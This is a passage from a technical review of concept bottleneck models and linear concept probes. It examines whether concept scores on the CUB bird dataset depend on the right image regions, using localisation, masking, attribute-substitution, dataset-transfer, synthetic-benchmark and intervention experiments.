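If five clues each appear in half of the photographs and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The second term is the chance that a photograph contains none of the clues, which is 0.5^5 if the clues occur independently. Clues that always appear together lower the bound no more than a single clue would.

Testing on new photographs doesn't reveal the substitution, because they show the same species, in which yellow breasts still occur with yellow bellies. Held-out accuracy is nevertheless a common measure of quality. *LG-CAV* (2024), which proposes a way to train concept activation vectors, uses it to estimate whether a vector faithfully represents its concept. More direct tests check which part of the picture a score comes from, hide that part, or change the attribute while leaving the rest of the bird the same.

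### Where the score peaks

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* ran a localisation test on its patch-based CBM. Each score comes from a single small patch that is known exactly, so nobody has to estimate where the evidence came from. For each photograph and concept, the test has three steps:

1. Find the patch with the highest score and take its centre.
2. Find the CUB keypoint for the body part in the concept's name. For eyes, legs and wings, use the nearest visible one.
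3. Count the concept as correctly located if the two points are less than 0.15 of the image width apart, which is about 34 pixels out of 224.

The audit used only pairs where the concept was present, the worker rated their certainty as "probably" or higher, the unit also predicted that the concept was present, and the keypoint was visible. That left about 68,000 pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on instance-level labels. The table gives the share of concepts that each model located correctly.

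| Body region | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All | 0.42 | 0.48 |

A circle with a radius of 0.15 image widths covers about 7% of a square picture, so a randomly placed peak would land within that distance of a part about 7% of the time, or less if the part is near the edge. The class-level model's rate for tails is well below that, so its "brown tail" score consistently peaks somewhere other than the tail.

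The 0.80 for head concepts is easier to reach than it looks because the beak, crown, forehead, eyes and throat are so close together that one peak can count as correct for several of them. A stricter check takes two concepts that share a description, such as "black wing" and "black back", and tests whether the peak for "black wing" is closer to the wing than to the back. The class-level model passed 51.9% of the time and the instance-level model 56.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Instance-level labels help, but even with them the scores barely separate neighbouring parts of the same colour.

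### Why the head stands in for other parts

With class-level labels, a patch that identifies the species predicts the labels of all 112 concepts. The head is often the best such patch because the beak, the eyes and many distinctive markings are close together there. Training never uses the keypoints and favors whichever patch best predicts the label. One patch is enough because the model keeps only the highest score.

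Hidden parts strengthen the incentive to predict a concept from other parts of the image. If the tail is covered, a unit that detects tails will not match the class-level label for the tail, but a unit that responds to the head will.

Instance-level labels weaken the shortcut because they can differ between two birds of the same species. With these labels, the ratio of correctly located head concepts to correctly located body concepts fell from 4.4 to 1.3, but head concepts were located less accurately, with two in five peaking too far from their part. Tails and legs were difficult with both kinds of label, probably because they are small and stick out from the bird.

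### Networks that see the whole image

An ordinary CBM is harder to test. Its concept neurons usually take the average of a grid of features, so a neuron's raw score splits into one contribution per grid position:

$$v \cdot z + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} v \cdot F_p + b,$$

where $F_p$ is the feature vector at position *p*. The same holds for a linear probe on averaged features. But in a deep network, $F_p$ can depend on nearly the whole photograph. A large contribution from the wing position may still rest on the head. The audit left ordinary CBMs and CEMs out of its localisation test for this reason.

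Huang and colleagues tested concept scores with Grad-CAM++, which uses gradients to estimate how much each image region raised a score. They cropped the photographs to the bird, drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the peak of the resulting map, and checked whether the annotated part was inside. For ordinary concept bottleneck models trained on class-level labels, the box contained the part only 11.7% to 26.2% of the time across eight backbones.

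If the images were the usual 224 pixels wide, the box covered 16% of each image, so the lowest of these scores are no better than a randomly placed box would get. All the scores below 16% came from vision transformers. The CBMs may have ignored the named parts, or Grad-CAM++ may work poorly on that type of network.

Huang and colleagues' own design, which compares image regions with learned examples of bird parts, reached 42.4% to 70.5%. Its maps come from those comparisons instead of Grad-CAM++, so the change in mapping method could explain some of the improvement.

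### Hiding the part

If a "black wing" score depends on the wing, hiding the wing should lower the score. But hiding any part of the image may lower the score, so the test needs control masks. For each concept that was present, the audit blurred the part named in the concept and compared the drop in score with the change from blurring a random area or an unrelated part. Both models in the table were trained on class-level labels.

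| Measure | Patch-based CBM | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when the named part is blurred | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| Same drop minus the drop for a random area | 0.355 | 0.017 |
| Same drop minus the drop for an unrelated part | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| Predicted species changes | 29.1% | 19.4% |

The two drops in the first row are not comparable because the patch-based scores run from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the models also differ in backbone, cropping and the pairs tested. Drops within the same model can be compared. In the patch-based CBM, blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by 0.284, about two thirds as much as blurring the right part. In the CEM, blurring an unrelated part lowered the score by 0.031, nine tenths as much as blurring the right part, so the score for a wing concept falls nearly as much when the belly is blurred as when the wing is.

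The drops in the CEM may be small partly because the sigmoid flattens near 1. A raw score that falls from 5 to 3 lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.953. But the flattening also affects the control masks, so it doesn't explain why the right mask has so little extra effect.

Blurring the named part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of pairs, even though the concept scores barely changed. This can happen because the final classifier takes vectors as input, and these can change while the scores stay the same. The audit reports this rate only for blurring the named part, so some of the changes may come from blurring in general.

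The patch-based CBM again relied on the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of pairs. Blurring the other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by 0.135 and changed the predicted species in 13.9% of pairs.

Raman and colleagues had already compared relevant and irrelevant masks. They blacked out either the part that a concept describes or the part that another concept describes, and measured the average change in the first concept's score. They used COCO as well as CUB. COCO contains everyday scenes, and its concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. ProbCBM is a variant that represents each concept by a probability distribution over vectors.

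| Data and model | Relevant part masked | Irrelevant part masked |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB, ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO, ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On CUB, no model's predictions changed noticeably more with the relevant mask. Filling the masked area with the average colour of the training images instead of black gave a similar result. In a separate test on tails, masks with a radius of up to 30% of the image width had little effect on confident predictions about tail colour and shape. Raman and colleagues suspect that the models infer the tail from the chest, perhaps because some training photographs hide the tail.

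The ordinary CBM did better on COCO, where each image has its own labels, so a model can't infer "bowl" from the class. This fits the audit's finding that scores depend more on the right region when labels vary within a class, though COCO also differs from CUB in many other ways.

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as possible improvements, but their masking results give little support for this on CUB, where both models hardly react to either mask. By their standard, a good unit reacts strongly to the relevant mask and weakly to the irrelevant one. ProbCBM on COCO comes closest, reacting three times as strongly to the relevant mask as to the irrelevant one, but blacking out the object still produces a change of only 0.024.

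In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) blacked out the part each concept names in images given to two CBM designs that learn from surrogate labels. On CUB, the concept scores kept 87% and 90% of their value. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the insensitivity, because a neutral raw score gives 0.5 on the sigmoid scale, not 0. The 87% corresponds to a fall from about 0.86 to 0.75. The study used no control masks, so we can't tell how much of the fall was specific to the named part.

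They also used GPT-4o, which can interpret images, to check whether the concepts behind each prediction were present in the picture. It judged them present 45% of the time for the first design and 68% for the second. But the second design was worse at locating concepts, as its Grad-CAM maps covered the named part 54% of the time, compared with 65% for the first.

### Changing one attribute

Hiding a part removes its colour, shape and pattern together. The SUB benchmark of Bader and colleagues instead changes one attribute and tries to keep the rest of the bird the same, for example by giving a blue jay a yellow crown. A unit that responds to blue jays rather than to crown colour will still give "blue crown" a high score on that image.

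Image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions were similar. They then continued generating the pictures separately and discarded the second one.

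They started with 33 species that the generator drew reliably and 45 attributes that an image-question model could recognise. For each combination of species and attribute, they made 500 images and kept the 50 in which that model was most confident that the new attribute was present. Human checks removed more combinations, leaving 768 combinations and 38,400 images.

The benchmark reports S+, which is how often a unit detects the added attribute, and S−, which is how often the unit for the removed attribute correctly outputs "absent". *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of standard measures for CBMs, has adopted both. The table shows S+ and the error rate for removed attributes, which is 100% minus S−. For the CBMs, S+ covers the 17 SUB attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts.

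| Model and labels | Detects the added attribute | Still reports the removed one | Accuracy on real CUB images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| CBM, joint, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| CBM, independent, instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 81.6% |
| CBM, joint, instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 83.4% |
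| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Every CBM that Bader and colleagues tested detected the added attribute less than half the time. They stress that this is worse than flipping a coin, but a coin is a poor baseline because most labels are "absent" and training biases units toward that prediction. One CBM, which trained a separate network for each concept, detected the added attribute in 0.4% of cases and never predicted that a removed attribute was present, so it predicted "absent" almost every time.

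The first two columns show that the CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the missing attribute more often than the visible one, despite an accuracy of about 96% on real photographs. This is strong evidence that they predict what is typical of the species. Training on instance-level labels reduced false predictions of the missing attribute but did not improve detection of the visible one.

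The CEM looks much better here than in the occlusion test. The two models may not be comparable, since this CEM had a concept accuracy of 77.9% on the real images and the audit's CEM had 94.9%.

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models, which had to pick one attribute from a group such as crown colours. The models picked the added attribute 39% to 47% of the time and the removed one 18% to 27% of the time. Random choice would give 9% for each. These models didn't learn from CUB's majority votes, so class-level labels can't be the only reason that models associate blue jays with blue crowns.

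Some of the errors may also occur because the pictures are generated. People had no trouble with them, but a network can be sensitive to differences that people don't notice. Testing the network on unaltered blue jays from the same generator would measure this effect.

### Tests on linear probes

The closest equivalent for probes is in the localisation study by Huang and colleagues, which included post-hoc CBMs, which are built from linear probes. The table averages their results over backbones.

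| Backbones | Ordinary CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Five convolutional networks | 22.7% | 39.6% |
| Three vision transformers | 12.6% | 13.2% |

On convolutional networks, the linear projections peaked near the right part considerably more often than the bottleneck neurons did, although they still missed it most of the time. The bottleneck neurons, however, agreed clearly better with the labels. If the result holds up, training a backbone on class-level concept labels may improve agreement with the labels but make concept scores depend more on the wrong parts of the image. The evidence comes from one study and relies on Grad-CAM++ maps.

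Other work on probes shows how they could fail such tests. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that because researchers fit each concept activation vector separately, vectors for concepts that occur together can point in similar directions. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a vector can also encode a concept's position. If the images used to fit it mostly show the concept on the left, it may represent the concept being on the left.

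Some linear methods are trained to locate concepts. The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes one, Net2Vec, which fits a linear classifier to individual positions in the network's activation maps, using outlines of the concept as labels. Its success doesn't mean that a probe trained only on whether a concept is somewhere in the image can also locate it.

None of these studies tests a standalone linear probe trained on CUB's labels with images that hide the named part or replace an attribute. Filling this gap would take little work, since the SUB images are public and the CLIP probes of Oikarinen and colleagues cover the same 112 concepts.

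### Unnatural images and concepts without a location

A bird with a blurred or black patch is unlike anything in the training data, so a score may change just because the image is unusual. Another experiment by Raman and colleagues suggests that this matters. They made simple images in which each position holds a triangle or a square, independently of the others. Masking the relevant shape changed a CEM's scores by 0.380, but masking an irrelevant one changed them by 0.355. Correlated concepts can't explain the second figure. An ordinary CBM's scores on the same images changed much more when the relevant shape was masked (0.500) than when an irrelevant one was (0.052), as they should.

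That CBM nevertheless failed a harsher test, in which Raman and colleagues searched for the most damaging change outside a shape's region. They could move the score from one extreme to the other. Such a search finds weaknesses that may never matter on ordinary images, so it gives little information about which evidence a unit normally uses.

A concept score can peak in the right place even if the unit responds to the wrong property. For example, a "yellow belly" score could peak on the belly because of its stripes. Blurring the belly would also lower that score, so only a substitution test can separate the effect of the colour from that of the stripes.

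Some concepts, such as overall size, overall shape and primary colour, have no single location. The audit excluded these three from its localisation test because no keypoint corresponds to them. In the framework of Raman and colleagues, the relevant region for such a concept is the whole image, so every unit passes automatically. Size is especially hard to test because a photograph often contains nothing to judge scale by. In that case, the only way to tell that a bird is small is to recognise what kind of bird it is.

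## Whether concepts learned on one dataset hold on another

In most of the experiments so far, researchers fitted a unit and tested it on images from the same dataset. Users of post-hoc CBMs often can't do this, because nobody has labelled the images for their own task, and labelling *m* concepts takes about *m* times as much work as labelling one. But a linear probe can learn from any images that show the concept, so researchers often use another dataset that already has labels. A common choice is Broden, which combines four earlier datasets and has labels for more than 1,190 objects, object parts, colours, scenes and textures (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2023).

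A researcher can fit a "striped" probe to Broden's pictures of striped textures and then apply it to birds. The word means the same in both places, but the images look different. This is covariate shift. If "aux" stands for the auxiliary (borrowed) images and "task" for those on which the unit will work, then

$$P_{\text{aux}}(x) \neq P_{\text{task}}(x) \quad\text{but}\quad P_{\text{aux}}(c \mid x) = P_{\text{task}}(c \mid x).$$

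A probe that perfectly separates striped textures from plain ones can still fail to detect the stripes on a wing, where they are small, curved, and cover only part of the image.

### Two probe datasets, two explanations

Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that an explanation of a network depends on the dataset its example images come from. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both component datasets of Broden.

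They first fitted a sparse logistic regression that predicts the network's answer from the concept labels. With ADE20k, the main concepts behind "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal they were plaything and road. They then used NetDissect, a method that names a neuron after the concept whose labels best match its activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One was a pool-table neuron according to ADE20k and a horse neuron according to Pascal. (The appendix of the preprint, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), puts the count at 69.)

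The third test used concept activation vectors, the directions that linear probes learn. For 32 fairly common concepts, probes trained and tested on the same dataset had a mean AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the directions learned from the two datasets for the same concept were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.08. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in how often concepts occur partly explain this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

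As with the Elements projections, the low similarity doesn't prove that the probes' scores disagree. Testing the Pascal probes on ADE20k images and the ADE20k probes on Pascal images would have shown whether they do, but the paper reports AUCs only within each dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. They trained logistic regressions to predict the concepts from a pretrained network's features, then compared their average precision with that of the classes. Median average precision was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes, and on CUB it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than a bathroom. The network is therefore unlikely to recognise bathrooms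 by detecting these objects first.

The CUB figure of 2.3% looks worse than it is. To compare concepts with classes fairly, Ramaswamy and colleagues computed precision as if each concept were as rare as a single species, or 1 in 200. For a unit with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the precision at a base rate *q* is

$$\frac{q\,r}{q\,r + (1-q)\,f}.$$

A unit with recall *r* = 0.8 and false-positive rate *f* = 0.05 has a precision of 80% if a fifth of the photographs show the concept, but only 7% if 1 in 200 do. The classes had another advantage in the scene experiment, because all the network's weights were trained to recognise them, while only a linear readout of fixed features was trained for the concepts.

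Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset similar to the network's training data. They add that few labelled datasets exist, so most researchers have little choice.

### A bound on the error after the move

Schmalwasser and colleagues turned the problem into something a researcher can estimate. They use a theorem from domain adaptation, which studies models that learn from one kind of data and work on another. Let $J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)$ be the average absolute error of a concept projection π on the borrowed images and $J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$ its average absolute error on the task images. With a chosen level of confidence,

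$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi) \;\le\; J_{\text{aux}}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

The terms on the right are:

- $J_{\text{aux}}(\pi)$, which the researcher can measure, because the borrowed images have labels;
- $\hat d$, the estimated divergence between the two collections, explained below;
- Ω, an allowance for having a limited number of images, which grows with the flexibility of the projection and the confidence required;
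- λ, the lowest combined error on the two collections that any single projection of the same form can reach.

For yes-or-no outputs, any two projections give different answers on some fraction of the borrowed images and some fraction of the task images. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two fractions across all pairs of projections.

The bound follows in three steps. Let π* be the projection that reaches λ. On the task images, π can be wrong only where π* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the task images exceeds their rate on the borrowed images by at most half the divergence. On the borrowed images, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these terms gives the bound, with Ω accounting for the use of samples.

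λ is negligible only if a single rule is correct for both collections and a linear projection can express that rule on both kinds of image. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat λ as negligible because the first condition holds under covariate shift, but nothing guarantees the second. If λ is small and the candidate datasets are equally large, which dataset is the better source depends on the error on the borrowed images and the divergence.

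### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

Nobody can check every pair of projections, so Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate the divergence indirectly:

1. Pass both collections through the frozen backbone and keep the activations.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell from the activations which collection an image belongs to.
3. Measure its error rate ε on held-out images and compute $\hat d \approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$.

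The divergence is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5), 1 if it is wrong a quarter of the time, and 2 if it never errs. A divergence of 2 adds 1 to the error in the bound. No yes-or-no unit can have an error above 1, so the bound then holds for any unit. A classifier could probably separate photographs of birds from close-ups of fabric with almost no errors. The estimate is therefore more useful for ranking candidate datasets than for guaranteeing that a unit will work.

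Training a concept probe on a separate dataset requires no concept labels from the task. However, the probe may separate images with the concept from images without it by something unrelated to the concept, such as picture quality. A "striped" probe might still transfer well despite that difference.

### Four training sets for the same concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues again used the synthetic Elements images. They fitted linear projections to four correctly labeled sets of images, then applied the projections to the task images, which each contain one object. They again compared a learned final classifier with the oracle classifier.

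| Images used to fit the projections | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned classifier | Oracle classifier | Cosine similarity to reference direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
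| Out-of-distribution images, such as abstract patterns | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

The last row corresponds to borrowing a texture collection. The units were 98% accurate on held-out images of the kind they learned from, but 77% accurate on the task's images. Accuracy with the learned classifier showed no sign of this failure. With the oracle classifier, accuracy fell to 21%, compared with about 3% for guessing. This is a larger fall than 77% concept accuracy might suggest, because an image counts as correct only if its shape, colour and texture are all right. If the three were independent and equally reliable, 21% accuracy would mean each was right about 59% of the time.

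The second row has the lowest concept accuracy on the task, 0.70, even though the oracle classifier was almost perfect when given its scores. Its directions were also as close to the reference as those fitted on the task itself. A badly placed threshold would explain both the low accuracy and the good directions and scores. Several red objects presumably activate a "red" direction more than one does, so a single object may never cross a threshold learned from crowded images. If the 36 classes combine three, three and four options, then each image shows three of ten concepts, and units that always output "absent" would have an accuracy of exactly 0.70. Moving the threshold would fix such units, but the units in the last row need a new direction.

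Both multi-object datasets resemble the images used to train the backbone, but units fitted on either one had lower concept accuracy than units fitted on task images. The advice to choose data similar to the network's own training data is therefore incomplete when the network is later used for a different task.

Measures of leakage did not reveal the problem. The conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues, which estimates how much the scores add once the true concepts are known, was between 0.0040 and 0.0048 for all four sets.

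Schmalwasser and colleagues then compared the estimated divergence with the change in the units' error for every pairing of the four sets as source and target. The correlation was above 0.9, partly because a quarter of the pairings match a set with itself, where both quantities are close to zero. The table fits the pattern imperfectly. Concept accuracy fell more in the second row (0.30) than in the last (0.21), although the out-of-distribution images had the highest divergence.

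Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with Broden and CUB and found a correlation above 0.85, but this is weaker evidence. Two datasets allow only four pairings, two of which pair a dataset with itself. To imitate a researcher who has no labels for the target dataset, they also took the images with a concept from the source and those without it from the target. When the datasets differ, a probe can classify its training images correctly by recognising which dataset each came from. They also had to match the vocabularies by hand, pairing CUB's "upperparts" with Broden's "body". Because these are different concepts, λ may not be negligible here.

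### Adapting the concepts to the new images

Other researchers try to adapt the concept units to the new domain. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) adjusts the concept vectors of a post-hoc CBM on unlabelled images from the new domain, using another model's guesses at the final class (pseudo-labels). *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) trains a model on labelled images from one domain and unlabelled images from the other. Neither method needs concept labels in the new domain.

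Both approaches assume that the new domain has no human concept labels, so neither can check its concepts against them. A particular risk with class pseudo-labels is that the vector for "striped" drifts toward whatever helps predict the class. Higher task accuracy after adaptation wouldn't show whether this had happened, because even random projections perform well on the task.

### New backgrounds for the same birds

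A CBM trained on images from its own task doesn't rely on data borrowed from another dataset, but it still faces a distribution shift if the images change after training. Koh and colleagues tested this with TravelingBirds, a dataset they made by cutting the birds out of CUB photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, they gave each species its own randomly chosen type of background, such as a forest path for black-billed cuckoos. In the test images, they reshuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos appeared in a coffee shop instead.

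| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 62.7% | not measured |
| CBM, joint training | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| CBM, sequential training | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| CBM, independent training | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The concept error on ordinary CUB was about 3%, less than half the error on TravelingBirds. But the 3% comes from different models, trained on the original photographs, so some of the increase may come from cutting and pasting the birds rather than from changing the background. Testing the TravelingBirds models on new images that keep each species' training background would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report this test.

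Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' lower species error to the fact that species share concepts. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds. The background is therefore a poor clue to wing colour, even though it is a perfect clue to the species. They caution that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on the shift.

The low concept error doesn't show that the neurons' outputs depended on the wings in the images. With 48% of species predicted wrongly, a model that guessed the species and then looked up its concept labels would have the same 7% concept error if the confused species differed on 15% of their labels. The experiment also doesn't show whether bottleneck neurons or linear probes withstand the shift better, because Koh and colleagues fitted no probes to the standard network here.

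*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) supports the caution about the choice of concepts. It tested CBMs on images of waterbirds, usually shown against water, and landbirds, usually shown against land, using concepts that described either the bird or the background. Retraining with only the bird concepts raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination of bird and background by 6 to 13 percentage points. Retraining with only the background concepts lowered it by 8 to 12 points, while accuracy on the training groups hardly changed. Even a unit that represents water faithfully can therefore be a poor basis for classifying birds.

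*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) runs a similar test on concept directions in language models. In the training data, a text's environment strongly predicts its label. In the test data, this link is weaker, absent or reversed, while the overall share of each label stays the same. If a direction encodes the environment, its accuracy should fall as the link weakens or reverses.

### Synthetic benchmarks

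When a unit fails on real photographs, researchers can seldom tell whether the labels, the list of concepts or the model caused the failure. Synthetic images remove some of that doubt. *Explaining Explainability* introduced Elements, a synthetic dataset that lets researchers control both the images that train a network and those that fit a probe. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, go further and generate the whole task from a known rule. They also surveyed 123 papers on CBMs and found that 72 used CUB.

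Their main benchmark consists of cartoon robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. Nine body parts vary, and the feet come in ten shapes and the hands in six, which makes 7,680 different robots. In most of the experiments, the type depends on a score *s* that counts the features a robot has:

$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,(\text{pointy feet}) - 3\,(\text{knees}) - 2\,(\text{elbows}) - 16.5.$$

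Each feature counts as 1 or 0, and the robot is a Glorp with probability σ(4.2*s*). Someone who knew every feature could name the type correctly 99% of the time.

Researchers can change one setting of the robot generator while keeping the others fixed. They can choose the rule, how common each robot is, and whether foot shape counts as one concept or ten. They can present the robots as pictures, text or tables, lower the resolution until some parts disappear, and take concept labels from the true values or from another model. They can also delete labels, either at random or three times as often when the concept is present as when it is absent.

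One experiment simulates an incomplete list of concepts. The training images showed six of the ten robot foot shapes, and the test images showed all ten equally often. One CBM learned the concept that matters, whether the feet are pointy or flat. Another learned a separate concept for each of the six shapes, as annotators might define them if they had seen only the training images. The first CBM classified 84.5% of the robots correctly and the second 77.6%, compared with 88% for a network without concepts.

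When given the true value of every concept, which rules out errors in predicting them, the second CBM correctly classified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with new feet. The first CBM reached 93% and 91%. For a new foot shape, all six of the second CBM's foot concepts are correctly "absent", so the model cannot represent that the foot is pointy. A set of concepts can therefore fail on new data even when every unit is faithful to its label.

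The closest test of whether probes transfer is a follow-up by Skirzyński and colleagues on a CEM trained with the same six foot concepts. They fitted a logistic regression to the CEM's internal vectors to predict whether a foot is pointy. When they fitted and tested it on separate sets of robots with new foot shapes, it was at least 99% accurate in all four training runs. When they fitted it on the training robots and tested it on the new shapes, its accuracy was 90%, 58%, 47% and 30%, where guessing gives about 50%. The vectors contained the information every time, but the direction that revealed it for familiar feet didn't reliably reveal it for new ones. Because accuracy varied so much between runs of the same model, one successful transfer is poor evidence that a probe will transfer again.

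In the second benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards, with 27 concepts for whether each row, column and block is correct. Lowering the resolution from 50 to 10 pixels per cell reduced the CBM's concept accuracy from 97.5% to 92.3%. The share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If the errors were independent, those shares would have been about 50% and 89%, so the mistakes cluster on certain boards. Average concept accuracy doesn't show how many inputs have every concept predicted correctly.

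### How far synthetic results carry over

Skirzyński and colleagues offer the benchmarks for diagnosing models rather than ranking them. They warn that accuracy on the benchmarks may be higher than on real data, and they expect a finding to carry over to a real task when the same mechanism underlies both.

The researchers checked one finding on real images. On the robots, a label-free CBM that learned its concepts from CLIP lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy on average when its concept scores were replaced with the true values. The researchers attribute this to leakage. On photographs of 25 CUB species, replacing all the concept scores lowered the species accuracy of a label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised that of a CBM trained on human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. On Derm7pt, a set of skin images with concepts labelled by clinicians, the label-free CBM fell from 69.7% to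 68.8%, and the CBM trained on human labels rose from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free CBM lost accuracy on all three datasets, but the loss ranged from 0.9 to 40.3 points, and the CUB result comes from a single training run.

Drawings can make concepts look easier than they are, because a robot's foot is either pointy or flat, whereas people disagree about whether a bird's belly is red or rufous. Poor labels on cartoon robots and geometric shapes may also understate how well CLIP and Grounding DINO label photographs, because both models learned from natural images.

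The most important difference from CUB is that the robots' parts vary far more freely. Round heads occur with every kind of ear, so a "round head" unit gains little by detecting an ear shape instead. On CUB, the main suspicion is that units detect one part in place of another that often appears with it. The robot generator could reproduce this problem because it controls how often each robot appears. A researcher could let round heads and triangular ears occur only together in training, separate them in the test, and fit bottleneck neurons and linear probes to the same images. Every label would be correct, so noisy annotation could not explain a "round head" unit that responded to triangular ears.

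## Changing a concept's value to test whether the model uses it

A "round head" unit could detect round heads perfectly and still have no effect on the model's answer. To test for an effect, a researcher intervenes by changing the concept's value inside the model and checking whether the answer changes. Koh and colleagues stress that this intervention changes what the model computes, not the actual bird or knee. For example, even if swelling usually accompanied arthritis without causing it, correcting the value of a "swelling" neuron could still improve the predicted arthritis grade.

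### Correcting a concept in a bottleneck model

On the knee x-rays, an intervention on one concept takes four steps:

1. The model predicts all ten concept grades from the x-ray and computes the severity $f(\hat c_1, \dots, \hat c_{10})$.
2. The researcher looks up the radiologist's grade $c_j$ for concept *j*.
3. The researcher replaces $\hat c_j$ with $c_j$ and leaves the other nine predictions alone.
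4. The model recomputes *f* from the new list, without going back to the x-ray.

Correcting two concepts lowered the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, which removes roughly half of the squared error. Koh and colleagues had ranked the concepts by how much correcting each one helped on validation images, so correcting two arbitrary concepts would probably help less. The assumed zeros in these labels may also account for some of the improvement. When a "correction" sets the bone-spur grade to zero because the participant never reached the arthritis threshold, it gives *f* information about the overall grade.

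For sequential and joint models on CUB, Koh and colleagues set a neuron's raw score to the 95th percentile of its training scores if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They don't enter the true label of 0 or 1 directly because *f* takes raw scores, which can be any number, and a raw score of 1 for "present" would correspond to a probability of only 0.73.

For rare concepts, this rule can set a weak value for "present". The rarest of the 112 concepts appear in about 5% of the photographs, so if the neuron ranks the photographs well, its 95th percentile is close to the lowest score among the birds that have the concept. To see how much the rule mattered, Koh and colleagues trained a joint model whose final classifier takes probabilities, so that they could enter 0 or 1 directly. Before any correction, it misclassified more birds than the original joint model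 (22.4% against 19.9%), but it responded better to corrections.

They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who looks at a wing can report its colour in one answer. Because they chose the groups at random, accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several groups. When a part was hidden in the photograph, they left the prediction unchanged according to the main text, but set it to "absent" according to the appendix.

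On CUB, the corrected values are class-level labels, so every bird of a species gets the same ones. After enough corrections, the final classifier's inputs identify the species it is supposed to predict. Koh and colleagues call the results optimistic because they depend on experts making no errors and on birds of the same species having the same concept values.

### What a failed correction can reveal

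Koh and colleagues trained one joint x-ray model with a weight of only 0.01 on the concept loss. Replacing the model's concept predictions with the radiologists' grades slightly increased its error.

Correcting a concept's value can make the model's answer wrong. The leaking "black wing" unit described earlier gives 0.7 for crows and 0.9 for grackles. If someone sets a crow's score to 1, the correct label, the model's answer changes to "grackle". This shows that the final classifier was using the score for something other than whether the wings are black.

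Incorrect training labels can also weaken the response. When Penaloza and colleagues randomly flipped concept labels during training, CBMs trained with cross-entropy gained much less from corrections at test time.

But *f* can also cause a weak response. In sequential and joint training, *f* is trained on predicted concept values and may never have received values as clean as the true ones. The form of *f* matters too. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small neural network they used for *f* on the x-rays with a linear layer, corrections helped less, even in the independent model. The concept predictor in that model was the same with either version of *f*, so the difference must come from *f*, though they could not explain it.

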